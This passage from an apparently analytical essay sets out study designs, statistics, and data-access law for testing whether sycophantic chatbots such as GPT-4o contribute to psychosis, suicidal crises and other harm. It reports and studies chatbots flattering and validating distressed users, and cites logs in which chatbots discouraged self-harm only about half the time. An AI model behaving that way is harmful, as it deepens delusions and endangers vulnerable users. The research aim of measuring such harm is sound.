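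A case-control study exposes nobody to a new risk. Its main ethical difficulty is privacy, especially when a person has died and relatives must decide whether researchers may read the conversations.

### Comparing models

The most direct way to test a ranking is to score each model for sycophancy, measure the rate of harm among its users, and correlate the two. SIM-VAIL compared nine models, and with that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of that size would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant result.

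For 80% power, the number of models needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z(r)]² + 3, where z(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

and r is the true correlation. If r is 0.5, this gives 29 models, and if r is 0.3, it gives 85. Each model also needs enough users, since one with 100,000 would have about ten cases a year at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and chance alone could easily make that seven or thirteen.

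Even 29 models might provide much less information than the formula assumes, because models from one developer aren't independent. They may share training data, raters, safety filters and an app, and their users are often the same people. A rough correction divides the number of models by

1 + (m − 1) × c₁ × c₂,

where m is the number of models per developer, and c₁ and c₂ measure how alike one developer's models are in their scores and in their rates of harm, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With nine models from three developers, and 0.7 for both c₁ and c₂, the nine are worth only about 4.5 independent ones. Five independent models would need a correlation of 0.88 to reach significance.

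This comparison can also be confounded, because people choose their models. Researchers could instead recruit people and assign each to one of many models, but they would need as many users as a randomised rollout, spread over many more arms.

The design raises few ethical problems because it can use anonymous totals for each product. The danger is that people in distress might choose a chatbot based on a published ranking that a few chance cases could reverse.

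### Comparing people with themselves

Another way to deal with differences between people is to compare the same person at different times. In a self-controlled case series, researchers study only people who had the outcome, and check whether it occurred more often during exposure than at other times. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that this removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same throughout, such as their genes, even if nobody has measured it.

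For a chatbot, researchers could take people who had a psychiatric emergency during a year in which they used both a more and a less sycophantic version. If each person spent a share r of the year with the more sycophantic version, a share r of the emergencies should fall in that time if the versions are equally safe. If that version multiplies the risk by k, the expected share is

p = r × k / (r × k + 1 − r),

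and the number of emergencies needed is about

[1.96 × √(r(1 − r)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − r)².

If each person spends half the year on each version and k = 1.5, the study needs about 194 emergencies, almost the same as the 196 in the randomised rollout. At the rates in that example, researchers would still need about 1.55 million users to observe 194 emergencies, but they would only have to collect data on the 194 people who had them.

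According to Bots and colleagues, the design's statistical power depends on the number of cases and the ratio of unexposed to exposed time. The design needs many more cases when the exposure is short. For example, the sycophantic update to GPT-4o was in use for about four days in April 2025. If it raised the risk of an emergency by half during those days, researchers would need about 3,300 emergencies over a year to detect the effect.

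Bots and colleagues list three assumptions that a self-controlled case series has to meet, and chatbots could violate two of them.

1. **The outcome is rare, or repeated outcomes are independent.** Serious crises are rare enough, but one suicide attempt can make another more likely. Researchers can deal with this by counting only each person's first.
2. **The outcome doesn't affect later exposure.** A crisis often does. In the case of drug-induced mania, the hospital's care plan told staff to keep the patient off ChatGPT. If people stop using a chatbot after an emergency, their later time without emergencies counts as unexposed, which makes the chatbot look worse than it is.
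3. **The outcome doesn't end the observation period.** Death does, so the basic design doesn't work for suicide.

If there is only one period of exposure, researchers can handle problems with the last two assumptions by starting follow-up when the exposure begins. For deaths, they could also use a related design, the case-crossover study, to check whether each person who died was more likely to have used the sycophantic version in their last week than in earlier weeks. Because this design uses only time before the death, it doesn't matter that the death ends the exposure. But a rising trend in chatbot use would make chatbots look dangerous even if they were harmless. Researchers can estimate that trend from people who didn't die and correct for it.

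Self-controlled designs also suit sudden events better than gradual ones. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide to drug safety studies, advises against them for long-term exposures and for outcomes that develop gradually. That rules out emotional dependence and many delusions as outcomes because they have no clear starting date, though a hospital admission does.

Mania remains a problem because it comes and goes in the same person. A man may choose a flattering chatbot during the week he becomes manic, and then enter hospital. Researchers who compared that week with a calmer one would wrongly blame the chatbot for his admission. It helps to study changes in flattery caused by company updates, because the company doesn't time them to suit one user's mood.

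Researchers can look for remaining bias with a negative control, an outcome that the chatbot can't plausibly cause. If admissions for appendicitis also seem to rise while people use the sycophantic version, something is wrong with the comparison. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (2026) cautions that the control outcome must not affect later exposure either. A broken leg would be a poor choice, because someone stuck at home with it may use the chatbot more.

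### GPT-4o's retirement as a natural experiment

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. If the model was harming people, harm among its users should have fallen afterwards. An interrupted time series can test this by projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring how far later events depart from it. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places. The data covered 59 months, with between 600 and 1,100 hospital admissions for acute coronary events each month, and admissions fell by about 11% after the ban.

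The basic model, in a corrected version from Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020), is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ,

where Yₜ is the outcome at time t, T is the time since the start of the study, T₀ is the time of the change, and Xₜ is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The earlier trend is β₁, the immediate jump is β₂, and the change in the trend is β₃. Researchers should decide in advance which kind of change they expect, because with enough choices they could find one that fits a random fluctuation.

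Comparing harm among all ChatGPT users before and after GPT-4o's removal would be impractical. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even if GPT-4o tripled their risk, removing it would lower the total number of cases by only 0.2%. Detecting that drop would take about 3.9 million cases in each period. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users came to harm each year, each period would have to last more than 40 years.

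Following only the people who had chosen GPT-4o would be far more efficient. If 0.1% of weekly users chose it, there would be about 900,000 people to follow. To detect a relative risk of 1.5, researchers would have to follow them for about ten and a half months on each side of the retirement. By early October 2026, almost eight months had passed since the retirement. But the period before it would start around the end of March 2025, and so would include both the sycophantic update and GPT-4o's first removal.

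Several other changes happened around the retirement. The dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and, for August 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then restored it for paying subscribers |
| 3 October 2025 | It announced that distressed conversations on models without extended reasoning would go to an updated GPT-5 Instant |
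| 22 January 2026 | It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
| 29 January 2026 | It announced the retirement |
| 10 February 2026 | It made GPT-5.2 Instant's tone more measured and grounded |
| 13 February 2026 | It retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and, for most users, GPT-5 |
| 3 March 2026 | It introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, with further changes to tone |
| 11 March 2026 | It retired GPT-5.1 |
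| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lost GPT-4o in their custom chatbots |

A fall in harm after 13 February could therefore come from the changes to the replacement models rather than from the loss of GPT-4o. OpenAI had also introduced age prediction for users under 18 in most markets, which could affect teenagers in particular. But rerouting distressed conversations could make GPT-4o look safer than it was. If the rerouting worked as described, many people who had chosen GPT-4o were already getting replies from GPT-5 Instant when they were distressed, so the retirement changed little for them.

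Exposure to GPT-4o didn't end for everyone on 13 February either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users made their own versions before the retirement, and GPT-4o remained available through the API. The people most attached to the model may have been the most likely to keep using it, so a study that counted everyone as unexposed after that date could miss the harm in the group where it is greatest.

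Losing the chatbot might itself cause distress. If a lonely man who regarded GPT-4o as his closest friend had a crisis in late February, after the model was withdrawn, his crisis would make the model look safer. Researchers would have to allow for a temporary rise in harm followed by a lasting fall. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) studies how people respond when AI companions change or disappear, using an interrupted time series of Reddit posts and control series to estimate what would have happened anyway. This design could show how long people express distress in their posts, but not how many of them needed hospital care.

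The staggered dates may be more useful than the February retirement alone. Free users lost GPT-4o in August 2025, paying users in February 2026, and some business and education users in April. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend staggering dates like this because an unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with every one. If harm fell in each group when that group lost GPT-4o, but not in the other groups, the evidence that the model contributed to the harm would be much stronger. The August 2025 change is harder to interpret because GPT-5 arrived at the same time. Researchers could also use people who only ever chose other ChatGPT models as a control group, since they experienced many of the same updates.

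Studying a change that has already happened would expose users to no new risk. But a company shouldn't withdraw a model that people depend on just to create a natural experiment. If it has to withdraw one, it could end users' access in random order over several weeks and learn much more than if everyone lost access at once.

### When a study finds no harm

A small trial may report that none of its participants came to serious harm. The rule of three gives the highest risk that is still compatible with this result. If n people have no events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. It follows from asking how large a risk p could be while leaving a 5% chance of seeing no events:

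(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If 350 people use a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks and none has a suicidal crisis, the risk over those three weeks could still be as high as 1 in 117. One arm of the trial of personal advice had roughly that many people. To rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to follow 30,000 people for three weeks and observe no crises.

No patients died by suicide in the FDA's 24 trials of young people, but by the same rule, this was only mildly reassuring. If about 2,200 of the patients took an antidepressant, their risk of suicide during these short trials could have been as high as 1 in 730.

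Recording zero events is also weak evidence of safety if researchers could have missed one. Someone who stops answering questionnaires may be bored or in hospital. The rule of three also applies to the total risk in one group, not to the risk the chatbot adds. If the total risk were zero, the chatbot could not have added any, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 could be what the same people would have faced without it.

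### Flagging users in danger

A score could pass all these tests and still be poor at finding the people who need help. Suppose that a system identifies 80% of the users who will have a crisis within a year (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity). If 1 in 10,000 users has a crisis, then among a million users:

- 100 will have a crisis, and the system flags 80 of them
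- 999,900 will not, and the system flags 49,995 of them

Only 80 of the 50,075 alarms, or about 0.16%, flag someone heading for a crisis. This share, the positive predictive value, falls as the outcome becomes rarer, even if the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Researchers would need about 62 people who had a crisis to check the claimed sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points. If 1 in 10,000 users has a crisis each year, finding that many would mean following about 620,000 users for a year.

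Research on predicting suicide has faced the same problem for decades. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* pooled 102 models. The odds of suicide were 7.7 times as high among people classed as high-risk as among the rest, a much stronger association than anyone has found for a chatbot's sycophancy. But the models identified only 44% of the people who died by suicide (their sensitivity), and correctly classed 84% of those who didn't as lower-risk (their specificity). In 36 cohort studies, which followed people over time, 2.8% of those classed as high-risk died by suicide. If a chatbot company applied a model with that sensitivity and specificity to users with a risk of 1 in 10,000, about one alarm in 3,600 would be correct.

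Suicide remains hard to predict even with newer methods and a higher-risk population. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* used a language model on the records of patients who had recently left hospital. The 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk included 41% of those who died by suicide within seven days, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only about 0.19% of this highest-risk group died by suicide within seven days, and about 1.6% within 180 days.

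Overall accuracy can be high even when a system fails to predict crises. If 1 in 10,000 users had a crisis, a system that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of users. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* cites a review in which most models classified at least 80% of people correctly overall, but their accuracy in predicting future events was 1% or less.

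Whether suicide prediction is useful depends on what happens after an alarm, though these figures persuade some critics that it is useless. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of giving people at risk in American primary care a safety plan and telephone calls. At a specificity of 95%, this was worth the cost if at least 0.8% of alarms correctly predicted a suicide attempt, or 0.07% a death. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. If 0.16% of alarms were correct, the safety plan and calls would therefore be worth the cost if the alarms predicted deaths, but not if they predicted attempts.

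A chatbot company could set a lower threshold for showing a helpline number, which has almost no downside, though users may learn to ignore a number that appears too often. It would need a much higher threshold for sending the police to someone's home, because more than 600 people would get a frightening visit for each person in danger.

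## Linking chat logs to health records

Most of the designs in the previous section need both the developer's record of what the chatbot said to a user and a hospital's record of whether that user later fell ill. Neither organization normally sees the other's records, and the two may be hard to match because someone who opens a chatbot account may give only an email address. The Canadian researchers who compared physicians' examination scores with later complaints could match them because physicians practise under their own names.

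Record linkage, which joins data about the same person from separate sources, works best for psychosis and suicidal crises because they often lead to hospital care. Health registers don't record events such as a woman sending her sister a cruel message or a widower no longer answering his daughter's calls. To study bad decisions and dependence, researchers would have to survey people and link their answers to their chat logs.

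### The minimum dataset

| Item | Why a study needs it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version behind each reply | To match each reply with the right benchmark score | The developer |
| System prompt and memory settings | Both can change a chatbot's behaviour while the model stays the same | The developer; users know their own settings |
| Timestamps | To show whether the chats came before the illness | The developer; users who export their logs |
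| Amount of use | To separate the effect of the replies from the effect of long hours | Each developer, for its own product only |
| Conversation ratings | To test whether they predict harm | Nobody, until someone scores the chats |
| Prior diagnoses | To allow for people who were already ill | Doctors, hospitals and health registers |
| Later outcomes | To know who came to harm | Hospitals, registers and coroners; users and families for milder harms |
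| Comparison users | To show how often similar people came to no harm | Developers have their chats, and registers have their health records |

Researchers don't need the text of the chats once someone has scored them. For the man who believes that his colleagues are threatening him through the office calendar, one row of data might cover one week: the model version, memory switched on, 31 hours of use (nine of them between midnight and 5 a.m.), an average validation rating of 4.6 out of 6, no earlier psychotic episode, and admission to hospital 12 days later. The rows for earlier weeks would show whether the chatbot became more validating before he began staying up all night or only afterwards.

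### A linkage, step by step

Denmark would be a good place to try linking chat logs to health records, because every resident has a civil registration number that hospitals and public registers use.

1. The developer picks Danish users at random and invites them to take part. The invitation explains that researchers will compare the chatbot's replies with hospital records over the next two years. People decide before anyone knows who will fall ill.
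2. Volunteers log in to an independent consent service with their national electronic ID, which confirms their civil registration number. This gives the study an identifier that the hospitals also use.
3. The consent service and the health register turn the numbers into codes, using the same secret key. A separate linkage centre matches the codes without seeing the numbers, chats or diagnoses, and gives each volunteer a random study number.
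4. An automated judge scores the chats on the developer's computers, so that nobody's later illness can influence the scores. The developer sends the scores, versions and times to a secure computer system, labelled only with study numbers. The register sends diagnoses and admissions there in the same way. Researchers can analyse the joined data on that system but can't copy it.
5. Staff check each table of results before it leaves the system, and release only totals and averages.

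The secret key is necessary because a Danish number is a date of birth plus four digits, which allows only about 365 million combinations for a century of birthdays. If the service used a standard code without a key, anyone who obtained the list could encode every possible number within minutes and identify the person behind each code.

Without a national number, the centre would have to compare names, birth dates and postcodes, which people mistype. One solution is to encode pairs of letters instead of whole names and measure how many pairs two names share:

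similarity = 2 × shared pairs / (pairs in first name + pairs in second name).

"Larsen" contains the letter pairs la, ar, rs, se and en, and "Larson" contains la, ar, rs, so and on. They share three, so their similarity is 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6. The centre will sometimes link strangers if it accepts matches at 0.6, but it will miss people who misspelt their names if it requires 0.9.

The Danish search of clinical notes could not report exact figures for any category with fewer than five patients, such as mania, because someone might have recognised the patients. A study that broke down rare crises by model version would have many categories that small.

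### How matching errors and consent distort the result

Suppose 100,000 people use a sycophantic version of a chatbot and 100,000 use a franker one. If 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second have a crisis, the true relative risk is 2. The table shows what a study might find instead.

| What goes wrong | Crises, sycophantic version | Crises, franker version | Apparent relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
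| Nothing | 200 of 100,000 | 100 of 100,000 | 2.0 |
| The linkage misses 20% of crises in both groups | 160 of 100,000 | 80 of 100,000 | 2.0 |
| The linkage gives 20% of users a stranger's health record | 190 of 100,000 | 110 of 100,000 | 1.7 |
| 60% of harmed users of the sycophantic version consent, and 30% of everyone else | 120 of 30,060 | 30 of 30,000 | 4.0 |
| 10% of harmed users of the sycophantic version consent, and 30% of everyone else | 20 of 29,960 | 30 of 30,000 | 0.7 |

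Missing the same share of crises in both groups makes the study less precise but leaves the relative risk unchanged. Wrong matches make the two versions look more alike. In the third row, each group includes 20,000 strangers' records. If strangers have 150 crises per 100,000 people, those records add 30 crises to each group, while each group loses 20% of its own users' crises. A teenager who uses a parent's account causes the same kind of error, even if the account holder's identity is certain.

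Selective consent can bias the results more. People who fell ill after using a version criticised in the news might be keen to take part, which would double that version's apparent risk. If their illness instead made them suspicious of researchers, they might refuse, and the more dangerous version would look safer.

Asking for consent in advance, as in the Danish example, avoids most of this bias because a future crisis can't affect whether people agree. People prone to paranoia may still refuse, so the results might not apply to them. But if the developer randomly assigns chatbot versions after people consent, the comparison among those who agreed is fair.

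Requiring consent also makes the study smaller. If 2 million Danes used the chatbot and 10% of them consented, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 20 crises a year. The randomised study needed almost 200 crises to detect a relative risk of 1.5, so a study in Denmark alone would need about ten years of data.

### What each route lacks

Researchers could get some of the data in at least six ways, but none of them currently provides the whole dataset.

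| Route | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Users donate exported logs | Whole conversations and the user's own account | Unharmed users, medical records and often the model version |
| Developers analyse their own traffic | Versions, settings and millions of comparison users | Users' health before and after |
| Hospitals ask about chatbot use | Diagnoses and a clinician's assessment | The chats, and users who stayed well |
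| National registers | Hospital contacts and deaths across the population | Any systematic record of chatbot use |
| Courts order disclosure | Chats, company records and medical history for one person | Everyone who didn't sue |
| Chatbots connect to medical records | Chats and health data about the same person | Permission for research, and users who don't connect their records |

Donated logs can show how a chatbot replied in a crisis. In the Stanford study of 19 people who reported harm, chatbots actively discouraged self-harm only about 56% of the time, according to Futurism. The Human Line Project, which supplied many of those logs, has received 350 cases. Even if all 350 people donated their chats, researchers would have no unharmed users to compare them with. A better plan would be to ask all members of an existing health study for their logs, since they have already given researchers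 access to their medical records.

Developers have the opposite problem, as their data include many unharmed users but don't show which users were unharmed. Anthropic also keeps conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend between late 2024 and late 2025, it had to use conversations that users had rated, which probably include too many very good and very bad ones. To study illnesses that take months to appear, a developer could keep each conversation's scores, time and model version after deleting the text.

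Hospitals could collect much better information than they do now. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard calls for clinicians' case reports, published with patients' consent, as well as interviews with patients who have had delusions and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity. Clinical reports would be more reliable than press stories about the same people. To compare chatbots, however, hospitals would have to ask every new patient which ones they use, for how many hours and since when. Staff could also help willing patients export their logs. If researchers asked similar people outside the hospital the same questions, they would have the data for a case-control study, which might need only a few hundred patients.

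Denmark's registers can show health outcomes for almost everyone, but researchers can't look up who used which chatbot. The access rules also make it easier to bring chat data to the health records than to take health records to the chat data. The regional authority's legal office let the researchers who searched clinical notes do so without patients' consent, but Danish law prevents them from sharing the data.

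Disclosure in a lawsuit can produce nearly the whole dataset for one person, but a judge has little reason to order a company to hand over the chats of thousands of people unconnected to the case.

ChatGPT Health lets users connect their medical records, so the hardest part of linking their chats to those records is already done. But people who connected their records to get better answers have not agreed to take part in a study, and they may be sicker than other users or more attentive to their health. If someone disconnects their records during a crisis, researchers would also lose their data just when the outcome occurs. OpenAI could invite these users to join a study, with outside researchers in charge of the analysis and a national register to confirm what happened to those who disconnected.

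### Whether European law opens the logs

Researchers may soon have a legal right to some of OpenAI's data. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires designated online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers approved by a regulator. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The risks that OpenAI must assess include harm to users' mental well-being, so a study of chatbots and psychosis should fit the law's purpose.

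It is less certain whether the designation covers ordinary chats. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference talk that the Act has no separate category for very large AI services. The Commission therefore had to fit ChatGPT into an existing one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web.

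Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base, and that a chat need not involve a search. They compare the case with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. But they say it could be argued that the chat function is one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators reject that argument, researchers might get data on searches, such as a request to find a restaurant, but not on other chats, such as a user's questions about his colleagues.

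If chats are covered, the law could give researchers access to much of the minimum dataset. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' engagement histories and A/B test results. Companies must also provide documentation such as changelogs, which could show when a model or system prompt changed. The regulation is meant to help researchers combine these data with other sources.

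The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but under the Commission's regulation, the authorities must check for two others, which cover substantial public interest and scientific research. Researchers could therefore, in principle, study people who never volunteered, which would avoid the bias from selective consent. But those people would not have logged in with a national ID, so researchers would have to match them by email address or name, which would cause more errors. Article 40 also applies only to the chatbot company, so researchers would need separate permission to use hospital records.

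Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires approved researchers to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company that receives a request has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information. A company that has deleted old chats could give the first reason. Under the Commission's regulation, commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify stricter conditions.

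OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator would decide on applications for its data. The regulator's guidance, Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), contains several rules that would make a linkage study harder:

- The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons.
- Researchers need a separate application for each platform.
- A colleague who joins later needs a new application, as does anyone who wants to extend the period of access.
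- Researchers may not show the data to a journal's reviewers or use them for a second project.

An application filed in early January 2027 should get an answer by about the end of April. A study of illness that develops over years might need several applications, and the hospital researchers would have to be included in the first one.

The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies take advantage of this by interpreting "data" as aggregated, anonymised datasets they prepare themselves. Nobody can link such a dataset to individual health records.

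There is little reason so far to expect quick access. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data only since October 2025 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The law firm Matheson, writing after the Irish regulator published guidance in February 2026, says the regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide such data and had reportedly rejected one application (*Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*). Even public data can be hard to get. X granted only 4.7% of researchers' requests, and one organisation had to go to court in Berlin (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The separate right to public data would be of little use here anyway, because most chats are private.

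But if 1% of ChatGPT's search users in the EU took part, the study would have about 1.6 million participants, roughly as many as the randomised study of a 1-in-10,000 risk required. Their health records would be spread across 27 countries. The study could compare versions of ChatGPT but probably not different companies' chatbots, since no other stand-alone chatbot appears to have been designated.

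### What California will collect

The United States gives researchers no equivalent national right of access. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals and insurers but generally not chatbots that people use on their own.

California will instead require companies to report to the state under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243. The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. From 1 July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports.

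The number of referrals is a weak measure of harm. A company that reports ten times as many as a competitor may have ten times as many users. The number also has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's weekly counts of users who show signs of suicide risk. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, which could make the figures more comparable, but it doesn't require them to report how many users they have.

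According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft of the law would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to submit to regular independent audits. The final law dropped these requirements. It also bans identifiers and personal information from the reports, which protects users but makes it impossible to link the reports to health records.

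It's unclear whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. The law defines the term by what a chatbot can do, not how the company advertises it, and doesn't exempt general assistants as a group, although another analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions.

### Reporting harm as drug companies do

Drug regulators have a cheaper way to notice rare harms. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. In the United States, a manufacturer has 15 days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Analysts look for problems reported unusually often with one drug, which researchers then investigate in a proper study.

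Parts of such a system exist or have been proposed for chatbots. The state attorneys general have asked for public incident logs and complaint statistics. The Human Line Project collects cases from users and families, and Østergaard's case reports would add clinical detail. A system closer to the one for drugs would let clinicians, users and families report to a health authority, and require companies to report serious events they learn of. Each report would list the chatbot and version, the dates, the diagnosis, other possible causes such as drugs or lost sleep, and whether the user agrees to share the log. Approved researchers could study the reports and ask for the logs.

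Analysts can compare products even if they don't know how many people use each one. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio,

reporting odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d),

where a is the number of reports of psychosis for one chatbot, b is the number of other reports for it, and c and d are the same numbers for all other chatbots. Suppose that 100 of chatbot A's 500 reports concern psychosis, compared with 100 of the 1,000 reports for other chatbots. The ratio is (100/400) / (100/900), or 2.25. Psychosis makes up an unusually large part of the complaints about chatbot A, which is a reason to investigate.

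However, the ratio is easily distorted. If a newspaper story about chatbot A and psychosis prompts another 100 families to report cases they already knew about, the ratio doubles to 4.5 even though nobody else has become ill. These reports would be a reason to start one of the studies described earlier, but they couldn't replace it.

### Objections to sharing the data

Chat logs can be more revealing than medical records. They may contain a person's affairs, debts and half-formed thoughts, and details about friends who never agreed to be in a study. Removing names isn't enough, because a few facts about someone's job and family may identify them. Linking the logs to diagnoses would also create an attractive target for thieves. The best protection is to send only scores and times to the secure system, and to destroy the key to the codes after the study. But researchers could then no longer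 reread the conversations if someone doubted the scores. With users' consent, an independent custodian could keep a small sample of the text so that others could check the judge's scores.

A more worrying objection is that people may stop asking for help. Someone who fears that a message about suicide will reach a health authority may not write it, and some people confide in a chatbot because they can't tell anyone else. Companies could promise that data used for research will never reach the police, an employer or an insurer, and authorities could make that promise legally binding. Reports of individual harm could come from users, families and clinicians rather than from automatic scans of private messages. Some people might still be deterred, so a company could introduce reporting in different regions at different times, check whether users became less willing to mention suicidal thoughts,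 and change the system if they did.

Companies can also object that anyone could file a false or mistaken report and damage a product's reputation. Drug regulators handle this problem by treating each report as a suspicion. A chatbot regulator could do the same, remove duplicates, and ask for the log and a clinician's diagnosis before classing a case as confirmed. It would also have to keep the unconfirmed reports, because some of the worst-affected users will have deleted their chats or died without sharing their password.
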